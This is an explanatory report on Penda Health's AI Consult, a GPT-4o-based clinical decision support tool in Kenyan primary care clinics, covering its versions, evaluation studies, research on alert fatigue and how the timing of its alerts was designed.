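# AI Consult's green, yellow and red alerts in Kenyan clinics

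## The clinics, the clinicians and the versions of AI Consult

AI Consult is a clinical decision support tool, software that advises or warns clinicians about the patient they are seeing. Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, runs it inside its electronic medical record, where staff write notes, order tests and prescribe. As a clinician types, the record sends the notes, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a short comment. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose whether to open. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda chose this design partly to avoid alert fatigue, in which clinicians ignore warnings after seeing too many useless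 ones.

Reporters for the American broadcaster NPR described one such visit in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at Penda, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent the child home without the alert. Because it was yellow, she was free to leave it unopened. One case that ended well doesn't show how often the alerts help, and Njeri found them helpful about half the time.

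### Clinical officers and Penda's clinics

Njeri is a clinical officer, and clinical officers deliver most primary care in Kenya. After a three-year diploma and a one-year supervised internship, they diagnose, prescribe and refer on their own licence, without a doctor present. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the randomized trial of AI Consult that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

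Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. That is consistent with the trial, where the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. Clinicians using the tool have to read any alerts within that time.

Penda's clinicians regularly treat more than 300 conditions, in patients from two days old to the very elderly. Among the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis, 23% were under five and 1.5% were over 55. About 60% had a fever or an infection, 35% a respiratory complaint, 28% a gastrointestinal one and 5% a cardiovascular one, and many patients had more than one of these. Serious outcomes were rare, though the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival. It recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths. A tool meant to catch urgent problems therefore has to find a few among thousands of colds, rashes and stomach upsets.

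Mistakes are common in this kind of work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, cite Kenyan research that found clinicians at several levels of the health system often did not follow national guidelines, missed second illnesses, diagnosed patients late and overprescribed antibiotics. Their paper, the other main study of AI Consult, compares Penda clinicians with and without the tool during its rollout in early 2025.

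Penda is a for-profit social enterprise founded in 2012. Its clinics are open around the clock, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and are mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. More than 100 clinical officers work there. Korom and colleagues counted 87,931 visits of all kinds between 30 January and 18 April 2025, or about 1,100 a day. At that rate, Penda would have roughly 400,000 visits a year, somewhat fewer than the "nearly half a million" that OpenAI has given.

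Since 2017, the clinics have recorded all of these visits in Easy Clinic, a cloud-based system from an Indian company of the same name. Clinicians type the history and examination as free text and enter tests, diagnoses and medicines in separate fields. AI Consult needs an electronic record like this one because the model receives only what someone has typed.

### The rule-based reminders

Penda Health's first decision support system, introduced in 2019 and 2020, contained no AI. Penda described it as something like a spreadsheet in an entry for an innovation challenge at MIT. One column held patients' complaints and clinicians' diagnoses, and another held the guideline's recommendations for each. A complaint of a missed period brought up a urine pregnancy test, and a diagnosis of malaria brought up the health ministry's treatment guidance. Clinicians could turn a suggestion into an order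 with one click, and they had to accept or reject the suggestions before closing the visit.

Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose within 12 months from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. The gain was probably large, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 40% is a Kenyan health ministry estimate for care across the country, whereas Penda has described its own measure as the rate at which clinicians accepted the system's recommendations. Clinicians could accept a suggestion with one click and could not ignore it, so some of the rise may reflect clinicians choosing the easiest way to close a visit. Accepting a suggestion did change care, though, because it created a real laboratory or pharmacy order. Penda was also running other quality programmes at the time.

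Accounts of the system's reach differ too. Korom and colleagues call it narrow and mention reminders for "some common conditions", while Penda's challenge entry put its coverage at more than 90% of visits. These accounts can both be true if a limited list of common conditions accounts for most of the patients. A more serious limit was that the rules started from the complaint or diagnosis the clinician had entered, so they helped little when that entry was wrong or incomplete. Korom and colleagues still found large gaps in history taking, diagnostic accuracy and patient management.

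A later case from AI Consult shows how a language model differs from a table of rules. *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a patient whose clinician had entered bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count in the same record showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 grams per decilitre and unusually small red cells, which together point to anaemia. Looking up "tonsillitis" in a table of rules would return advice on tonsillitis. The language model received the whole record and flagged the anaemia, and the clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

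### Version 1: advice on request

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, saw a way to overcome the limits of fixed rules. Penda launched the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician who wanted a second opinion pressed a button in the record and chose one of several prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with the patient's notes. Clinicians could request a comprehensive consultation of several paragraphs, a management plan, or a summary of no more than one paragraph, which Penda added after clinicians complained about length. From September 2024, clinicians could also request a critique of the notes themselves.

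In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied how staff received and used the button. They analysed the system's logs for every visit at all 16 clinics from 1 February to 1 October 2024. They also recruited 42 staff members from eight of the clinics, chosen to include busy and quiet sites and heavy and light users of the tool. The participants were 26 clinical officers, 10 clinic managers, four nurses, a quality assurance manager and a business analyst. Researchers from PATH, a global health nonprofit based in Seattle, chose the clinics and the participants, which guarded against Penda selecting staff who were enthusiastic about the tool.

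Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the eight months. In total, clinicians pressed the button in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%). They preferred short answers, with the summary accounting for 61% of requests and the comprehensive consultation for 15%. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. That figure overstates clinicians' approval of the tool, because it comes only from those who chose to use it and then to rate its response.

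In interviews, 20 participants valued the tool's extra ideas on diagnosis, history taking and treatment. Thirteen said it reminded them of steps they had overlooked, and eight used it to learn. Thirteen said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague, though nine thought it could lengthen the consultation. Seven were sceptical at first or feared that the tool might replace them, but these concerns faded with training and encouragement from peers.

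Clinicians left the button alone partly for practical reasons. Connections dropped and the system hung. The model sometimes suggested drugs that were not on sale in Kenya or tests that clinics of this size do not usually run, and it once classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. But the main reason was confidence. When a case looked familiar, clinicians often saw no need to ask, and some kept the tool for complex or ambiguous patients. Obong’o and colleagues concluded that any tool that clinicians must choose to consult will go unused when they are wrongly sure of themselves, and recommended looking for alternatives. Njeri's patient fits their argument, since she thought the boy had a cold and would have had little reason to press a button.

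Published figures for the uptake of version 1 differ slightly. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, but give no date. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a review of version 1 by many of the researchers who later ran the trial, found that clinicians used it in 46.8% of consultations between July and September 2024. By September, use had passed 60% at seven of the 16 clinics; it was 81% at Kangemi and 41% at Umoja 2. Part of the difference between the published figures comes from their denominators. Obong’o and colleagues counted about 32,000 visits a month, including some for dental care, laboratory tests and telemedicine, whereas the safety review counted about 26,000 consultations a month. The 60% is probably the level that version 1 eventually reached, and its average over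 the year was well below that.

Even where clinicians did ask, Penda's reviewers found many cases in which they disregarded advice that was correct and usable.

### Version 2 and the studies of it

Version 2 followed in January 2025 and removed the button. The record now sends the notes to the model automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of the main fields and moves on, and the colour of each answer determines how much of the clinician's attention it takes. Coverage expanded from visits in which a clinician felt unsure to nearly all visits. The cost rose but stayed small. The safety review estimated half a US cent per request for version 1, and the trial reported four cents per patient for version 2.

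Four studies cover the two versions.

| Study | Version | Period studied | Clinics | Who paid or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obong’o and colleagues, uptake | 1 | February to October 2024 | 16 (interviews in 8) | Run by PATH and Penda researchers |
| Agweyu and colleagues, safety review | 1 | July to September 2024 | 16 | Run by Kenyan research institutes, PATH and Penda |
| Korom and colleagues, rollout study | 2 | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 15 | OpenAI paid |
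| Agweyu and colleagues, randomized trial | 2 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | 16 | Gates Foundation paid, PATH sponsored |

For the rollout study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. On OpenAI's web page, two digits of one group's count are swapped, which produces the higher total. The error is too small to affect any result. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients.

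The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in its control group had probably just spent eleven weeks working with the alerts. If they had learned from the alerts, the difference between the trial's two groups would be smaller.

The papers indicate that the rollout study and the trial used nearly the same tool. Korom and colleagues state that they studied the second version, from January 2025. Agweyu and colleagues name version 2.0 as the tool in their trial and call the one in the rollout study "almost identical". Both groups describe GPT-4o inside Easy Clinic, the same three colours and the same trigger when a clinician leaves a field, and Korom and Sarah Kiptinness of Penda are authors of both papers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) described the trial as a test of "the separate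 AI Consult 2.0 system", a description the papers do not support.

The software differed slightly between the two studies. Penda adjusted the prompt and sped up the software during the first month of the rollout. The trial paper specifies a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment had begun in April, so either the model changed in the first weeks or the date is wrong. The studies differed more in how clinicians were managed. During the main part of the rollout study, Penda coached clinicians on their response to red alerts and showed them how they ranked among their colleagues, while the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Where the two studies disagree, this difference in management is a more likely explanation than the software.

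### Funding, interests and regulation

OpenAI paid for the rollout study, took part in the analysis and writing, and employed seven of the 18 authors. Ten of the other 11 worked for Penda. OpenAI also selected the 108 physicians who graded the visit records, but they did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or even that it existed.

The trial was more independent of OpenAI. The Gates Foundation funded it. Neither the foundation nor OpenAI had any part in its design, its analysis or the decision to publish, but OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult. According to the trial paper, Penda had picked OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this support. Korom and Kiptinness hold stock options in Penda.

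PATH has a different kind of interest. Its chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, is a senior author of the trial and told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. PATH also says it helped develop a language-model decision support system in Kenya, a description that fits AI Consult. The funder, the Gates Foundation, also supports NPR's global health reporting, as NPR disclosed in its story.

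No medical device regulator has vetted the alerts. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board determined that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so the trial needed no device exemption. An ethics committee, the county governments and the national research commission approved the trial, but their approval did not license the product. In their safety review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues argued that tools like this need continuous monitoring after launch, and doubted that developers would take on the burden unless a regulator required it.

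### The tool in late 2026

Penda was still using AI Consult in 2026. Njeri's visit with the infant took place only a few months before NPR's report that summer. It is less certain which model the tool now uses. The published accounts name no model later than GPT-4o and describe no version of AI Consult after 2.0, but the most recent of them cover the 2025 trial. Penda could change the model without rebuilding the tool, because AI Consult relies on written instructions to a general model rather than special training. Penda originally favoured GPT-4o for its speed, because it thought a slower model's advice would arrive too late to use. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and regard their own results as a benchmark for one point in time.

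Ownership of AI Consult is divided. The trial paper separates the tool into a customized record system that belongs to Easy Clinic, a prompt that anyone may read, and OpenAI's model, which anyone may pay to use. CIO Africa's *Easy Clinic's AI Tool Cuts Diagnostic Errors, Featured By OpenAI* presented the whole tool as Easy Clinic's product. Outsiders can ask Penda for a working demonstration copy, which costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host. Commercial use requires a separate agreement.

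No published account describes a clinic outside Penda that treats patients with AI Consult. The larger current programmes in the region use other tools or have not named one. PATH has built a telephone information line for community health workers in Nigeria and has worked with Rwanda's government on software that listens to consultations and helps document them. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda and moving on to Kenya and other countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI team up to pilot AI solutions*. In Kenya, the first obstacle is a lack of electronic records. Korom told the IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, that very few of the country's outpatient providers keep them.

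## Alert fatigue and earlier attempts to reduce it

Clinicians were ignoring computer alerts long before medical records were connected to language models. Most research on the problem concerns drug interaction alerts, which appear when a clinician prescribes a medicine that may react badly with another one the patient takes. The software checks each pair of drugs against a database. An alert is accepted if the clinician changes the prescription and overridden if they go ahead anyway.

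### Why clinicians stop reading alerts

Reading an alert takes a few seconds and some concentration, which is worthwhile only if the alert might point out something the clinician has missed. After twenty unhelpful warnings, a clinician has good reason to expect little from the next one and may close it unread, even if it is correct, because true and false warnings look alike until someone reads them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook ones that could have prevented harm.

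Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more messages than they have time to sort. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

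The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Responses to the study's six new reminders did not fade, although desensitization predicts that they would. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

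This was a comparison between clinicians, not an experiment. One result also doesn't fit: clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a lack of complaints can mean that clinicians have given up on a system.

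### Override rates and their limits

Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and calculated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average of 90% across 16 studies, but those studies differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one system. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020.

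The override rate was lower in a primary care system whose managers had spent years removing unhelpful alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered 36 practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. From 2009 to 2011, clinicians there received 24,849 alerts about drug interactions likely to cause serious injury and overrode 60.2% of them. In an older primary care study with a lower threshold for alerting, doctors overrode 89.4% of alerts for high-severity interactions.

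Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the proportions may not hold for other clinicians. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43.

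Overrides are even harder to interpret when the alert concerns something other than a drug pair. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the 1,243 times it appeared. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which may be good care. According to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an override is not a direct sign of fatigue because it may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision.

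Researchers have rarely measured fatigue itself. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure it, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how often clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is a better test than counting alerts because it separates clinicians who have stopped paying attention from those who never found the alerts useful. It also takes more work, since someone has to judge which alerts clinicians should have responded to.

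### Sensitivity, false alarms and positive predictive value

An alert's sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger it. Its false alarm rate is the share of problem-free decisions that trigger it. Its positive predictive value is the share of alerts that flag a real problem. Clinicians experience positive predictive value directly because they see the alerts but not the decisions that passed without one.

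Positive predictive value depends on the other two quantities and on how common the problem is. If p is the share of decisions with a serious error, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then:

positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The table compares a loose alert with a stricter one, using an invented example in which 5 of every 100 decisions contain a serious error.

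| Per 100 decisions | Loose alert | Strict alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| True alerts | 4 | 3 |
| False alerts | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 61% |
| Serious errors missed | 1 | 2 |

The loose alert has a fairly low false alarm rate, but most of its warnings are false because there are 95 sound decisions for every 5 bad ones. Most of the strict alert's warnings are correct, but it misses one more error per 100 decisions. Nobody at the clinic would notice, because a missed error produces no message.

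Making an alert stricter prevents more harm only if clinicians then act on a larger share of its true warnings. If they act on half of the true warnings from the loose alert, they correct 2 of the 5 errors. To correct more than that with the strict alert, they would have to act on more than two-thirds of its true warnings.

A larger share of alerts are false when the problem they detect is rare, and primary care has many rare but serious problems. If only 1 decision in 100 contained a serious error, the positive predictive value of the loose alert would fall to 7% and that of the strict one to 23%, with no change in the accuracy of either.

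In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit, a positive predictive value of about 9%. Many of the others correctly identified an interaction, but the doctor was already dealing with it or it didn't matter for that patient.

### Sorting alerts by severity

A system can use both a loose alert and a strict one if it displays them differently. Suppose that everything that sets off the strict alert in the example also sets off the loose one. The strict alerts could appear as pop-ups, and the rest as optional notes. All 4 true warnings would still reach the screen, but clinicians would be interrupted about 5 times per 100 decisions instead of 13 or 14. But the notes would contain 1 true warning and 7.6 false ones, so only about 12% would be true, and clinicians might soon stop opening them.

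The Harvard practices used three levels of drug interaction alerts. If an interaction was life-threatening, clinicians had to stop one of the drugs before they could continue, which is known as a hard stop. If it was likely to cause serious injury, they could cancel the order or give a reason for overriding the alert. Alerts about less serious interactions appeared without interrupting them.

The main evidence for sorting alerts comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. They compared two academic hospitals that used the same software service to check for drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity, with hard stops for the most severe, while the other did not. Across 71,350 alerts in a year, clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that sorted them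 and 10% at the other.

| Alerts | Compliance with sorting | Compliance without sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% shows only that the hard stops worked, since clinicians could not prescribe past them. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative, because clinicians at both hospitals could override those. But the study was a retrospective analysis of logs from two hospitals with different staff and ordering systems, and either difference could have contributed to the gap. The study makes a good case for sorting alerts but can't show how much sorting achieves by itself.

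Removing the less serious alerts has produced smaller gains. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports on such a change, made in January 2014 at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Clinicians paid no more attention to warnings about duplicate drugs, and they accepted slightly fewer allergy alerts than before.

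Some of the rise may have occurred because the remaining interaction alerts were the severe ones, not because clinicians paid more attention. The hospital also did not change the display. Different kinds of alert still shared one window, in the same font and colour, and appeared only when the clinician tried to sign the orders. Cutting the number of alerts seems to help a little, but clinicians who have learned to dismiss a window may keep dismissing it.

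### Interruptive and passive alerts

Passive alerts don't interrupt clinicians, but they have a poor record of changing prescriptions. Seidling, Phansalkar and colleagues (2011), in *Factors influencing alert acceptance*, analysed 50,788 drug interaction alerts from three settings and found that clinicians accepted only 1.4% of the passive ones. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of the display, since systems like the one at Harvard reserve passive alerts for less serious interactions, which often need no change. A clinician may also read a passive alert and reasonably decide to do nothing. Still, such a low rate suggests that it is risky to put important advice in a message that users may leave unopened.

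Among the interruptive alerts, a better-quality display had the strongest reported association with acceptance, with nearly five times the odds (odds ratio 4.75). The odds were also higher with greater severity (1.74) and slightly higher for more frequent alerts (1.30), although simple alert fatigue would make frequent alerts less likely to be accepted. Clinicians were more likely to modify a prescription when the message explained in detail how to manage the interaction. The number of alerts is large, but these are associations in routine data, and the better displays may have differed in other ways.

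An interruption puts an alert on the screen, but it can't make the clinician think about it. In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) examined trials that compared advice requiring a response with advice that did not. Requiring a response made almost no difference to whether clinicians followed recommended practice. Adherence changed by 0.1 percentage points in the one study that adjusted for baseline differences, and fell by a median of 2 points in three others. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. They excluded hard stops, which make compliance compulsory, so the finding applies only to alerts that clinicians must answer but may reject.

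### Automatic advice and advice on request

The evidence is more favourable for advice that clinicians don't have to request. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005) reviewed 70 randomized trials, and the systems significantly improved practice in 68% of them. The strongest predictor of success was giving advice automatically within the clinician's normal work. The other predictors were giving a recommendation rather than just an assessment, giving it at the time and place of the decision, and using a computer to generate it. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

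Those results come mostly from comparing separate trials, which may differ in many respects besides whether the advice was automatic or on request. Van de Velde and colleagues avoided this problem by using only studies that tested two versions of a system against each other. Only three of the 66 studies they found compared automatic advice with advice on request. Adherence to recommended practice was a median of 22.2 percentage points higher with automatic advice, the largest effect of any feature they examined. None of the three studies provided the data needed to adjust for differences between the groups at the start, and the reviewers again rated the certainty as low.

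The two reviews used different methods and still agree, so the benefit of automatic advice is fairly believable, though its size is uncertain. The benefit also fits Penda's experience with version 1 of AI Consult, when clinicians often didn't press the button. But the wider evidence has serious gaps. Van de Velde and colleagues judged 65% of their 66 studies to be at high risk of bias. Fifty-three took place in the United States and none in Africa. In the few studies that measured patients' health, the features that changed what clinicians did appeared to make little or no difference to it.

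The threshold for an alert also matters more when advice is automatic. A system that checks every visit has to determine when advice is worth reading, which clinicians decide for themselves when they press a button to request it. Every false alarm from an automatic system reaches a clinician who didn't request advice.

### What language models change

Many false alarms occur because a rule responds to a code or a click without accounting for the circumstances. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples from hospital records. One alert told doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but it appeared when they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. A suicide-risk alert relied on old entries in the patient's problem list, such as depression, when it should have used the reason for the current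 admission. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) also attributes high false-positive rates to rule-based systems and says they handle complex or ambiguous information poorly.

A model that reads free text can take more of the circumstances into account. If the notes show that a patient has taken a drug safely since an allergy was recorded, or that the doctor has already arranged monitoring for an interaction, the model can withhold the warning. That could remove many of the alerts that were correct about the drugs but useless to the doctor. Advice that fits the patient better may also be more persuasive. In the one study where Van de Velde and colleagues could adjust for starting differences, using more of the patient's data raised adherence by 6.2 percentage points.

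In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarize the comments that clinicians leave when they override an alert, so that hospital staff can improve the alert rules. The model was not used to determine when to interrupt clinicians.

*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a system for patients recovering from heart surgery. Only predictions above a set level of risk produce an active alert, while less urgent findings appear only when a clinician opens the patient's dashboard. The system withholds any output that fails an automatic check of its claims, and each hospital unit can cap the number of alerts. These are sensible ways to address known causes of alert fatigue, but the design alone doesn't yet show that clinicians will respond any better. The log for reviewing withheld alerts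 was also still at the planning stage.

A language model that reads free text can find something to criticize in almost any set of notes, whereas a rule covers only the situations that someone wrote into it. The model's alert threshold is also harder to set exactly. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, staff could turn off every intermediate interaction alert by changing one setting, because the database had already assigned each pair of drugs to a category. A language model has no such list to edit, and Penda instead sets its thresholds through written definitions and examples in the prompt. Korom and colleagues report that red alerts appeared too often in early testing.

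A threshold written in the prompt leaves room for interpretation. Two patients with the same problem may receive different colours because their clinicians described it differently, and a new sentence in the prompt may affect cases its author didn't have in mind. Because the developers can't calculate the number of alerts from a table of rules, they have to run the model on real notes, count what it flags, and have clinicians judge how many flags were worth an interruption.

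## When the system reads the notes

Version 2 of AI Consult checks the notes each time a clinician finishes typing in a main field and moves on, which programmers call a "focus out" event. Clinicians do this anyway, so the check adds no step to the visit.

### From typing to an answer

Suppose a clinician records that a child has had a cough for three days, then clicks on the next field. The records system sends GPT-4o everything staff have entered about the visit so far, except the patient's identifiers, along with Penda's written instructions. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

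The process is asynchronous, so the clinician can go on typing or examining the child while it runs. The answer appears when it is ready.

Korom and colleagues list five fields that trigger a call. The table's last column gives examples of what a clinician could still change at each point.

| Field the clinician leaves | What the notes now include | What the clinician could still do |
|---|---|---|
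| Chief complaint | Vital signs and the reason for the visit | Repeat a measurement |
| Clinical notes | History and physical examination | Ask another question or examine the patient again |
| Investigations | Tests ordered | Add or cancel a test |
| Diagnosis | The diagnosis, with any test results | Reconsider the diagnosis |
| Medications | Drugs prescribed | Change a prescription before the patient collects it |

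Each call includes the whole record up to that point, not only the field the clinician has just left. Early calls therefore contain less information, but they leave more time to act. Njeri's alert about the infant's heart rate appeared while she could still listen to his chest.

Identifiers are easy to leave out when they have their own fields, but clinicians can also type a name into the free text. Penda trains them not to. When its data team checked the notes for the rollout study, it found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000. The team removed these from the research data after the visits, so the live tool may already have sent a few to OpenAI.

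### Too early or too late

If the system calls the model too early, the model receives an unfinished note and may flag that the clinician hasn't recorded a temperature or asked about vomiting, when the clinician was about to do both. If the call comes too late, the advice arrives after the clinician has made the decision and perhaps announced it.

Penda first explored calling the model only when a patient moved to another part of the clinic, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. The notes would usually be fuller by then, and the system would make only a few calls per visit. But in testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient before the advice arrived. If the advice conflicted with what they had said, they had to reverse their own plan, which Korom and colleagues say can be uncomfortable. For example, a clinician who had just told a mother that her son needed an antibiotic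 would have to find her in the pharmacy queue and explain why he didn't. The drug alerts at Johns Hopkins Bayview, which appeared only at signing, had a similar weakness.

A trigger based on location would also miss patients who go straight home. Some of them may need the check most, because a clinician who has overlooked a serious illness has no reason to order a test.

After several attempts, Penda settled on the focus-out trigger, which runs AI Consult when the clinician leaves a field. The advice usually arrives while the patient is still in the room, but the software can't tell whether the clinician has finished with the field. Someone who clicks away from a half-written note to look up a test result may set off the trigger too early. According to OpenAI, the trigger also sometimes worked inconsistently during the first month of the rollout, a problem that had not appeared in testing.

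Some comments in Penda's survey of clinicians suggest that premature calls continued. One clinician wrote that after a "stat dose" (a single dose given immediately), the tool "flags red saying the management is incomplete". The clinician had probably entered the urgent drug but not yet the rest of the treatment. Another complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management". Repeated calls could cause this because the model receives a fuller record each time, but its advice can also vary when the notes stay the same.

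### The loop of pop-ups

The clinician keeps working while the model runs, so its answer about one field can arrive when the clinician is already typing in the next. In testing, Penda found a serious fault in how the record handled this.

A red alert about the chief complaint might appear after the clinician had started on the clinical notes, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing. Acknowledging it triggered a check of the field now in use, so the record sent the model a clinical note that might be only two lines long. The model could reasonably flag the note as seriously incomplete and return another red alert. Acknowledging that alert sent the unfinished note again.

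Korom and colleagues describe a "painful cycle" of inappropriate pop-ups that caused alert fatigue among the tool's testers. The engineers fixed it by changing the trigger rules so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a new call.

The mistake was to ask for a judgement when the note was only two lines long. A better model would not have solved this problem, since a note that short does lack a proper history. The hospital alert about home medicines also came too early, and it used no AI.

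### Response time and the choice of GPT-4o

During the first month of the rollout, Penda staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the system was too slow to give many of them advice in time. The delay grew sharply with the number of calls the system was making at once. That is probably why testing had missed the problem, since a small group of testers would make far fewer simultaneous calls than 15 busy clinics.

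Penda re-engineered the software and cut the average response time to under three seconds, so most answers should arrive before the clinician's conversation with the patient has moved far. But some responses may be much slower than the average, and clinicians were still asking for more speed in the survey at the end of the rollout. When several requests are in progress, the most urgent answer may not come back first, and one clinician wanted red alerts to arrive before the others.

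Poor internet connections at clinics caused problems for version 1 and can also delay version 2, because the record system and the model both run outside the clinic.

Penda wanted a fast model, so it passed over reasoning models, which handle difficult medical questions better but take longer because they work through intermediate steps before answering. Penda also valued GPT-4o's ability to follow a few worked examples. Some stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, were not yet available. In the randomized trial, a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, or roughly 750 English words, also helped prevent very long responses.

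An entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes a Nigerian study in which two outpatient clinics used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini from 30 January 2025, the day Penda's rollout began. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received the model's feedback and could then revise the plan. Workers who have finished a draft and expect a review can more easily wait for a slower answer than workers using AI Consult, which has to deliver its advice between one field and the next.

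By late 2026, GPT-4o is several generations old. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test of how well models handle health questions, and models have improved much more since then. Small, fast models have improved too, so a clinic choosing today would probably give up less quality for the same speed. It would still need to test any new model at thousands of calls a day, because Penda's slowdown appeared only under heavy load.

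### Nearly eight answers per visit

In the rollout study, the model returned 155,450 responses over the 20,589 visits in the group with AI Consult, or about 7.6 per visit. That is more than one for each of the five fields. Clinicians go back to fields they have already left, and changing a decision after an alert triggers another call to the model.

Version 1 produced far fewer responses. Obong’o and colleagues counted 75,519 requests, about 1.3 for each visit in which a clinician pressed the button and 0.3 for each visit overall. The automatic trigger therefore increased responses per visit about 25-fold, although the two studies included slightly different kinds of visit.

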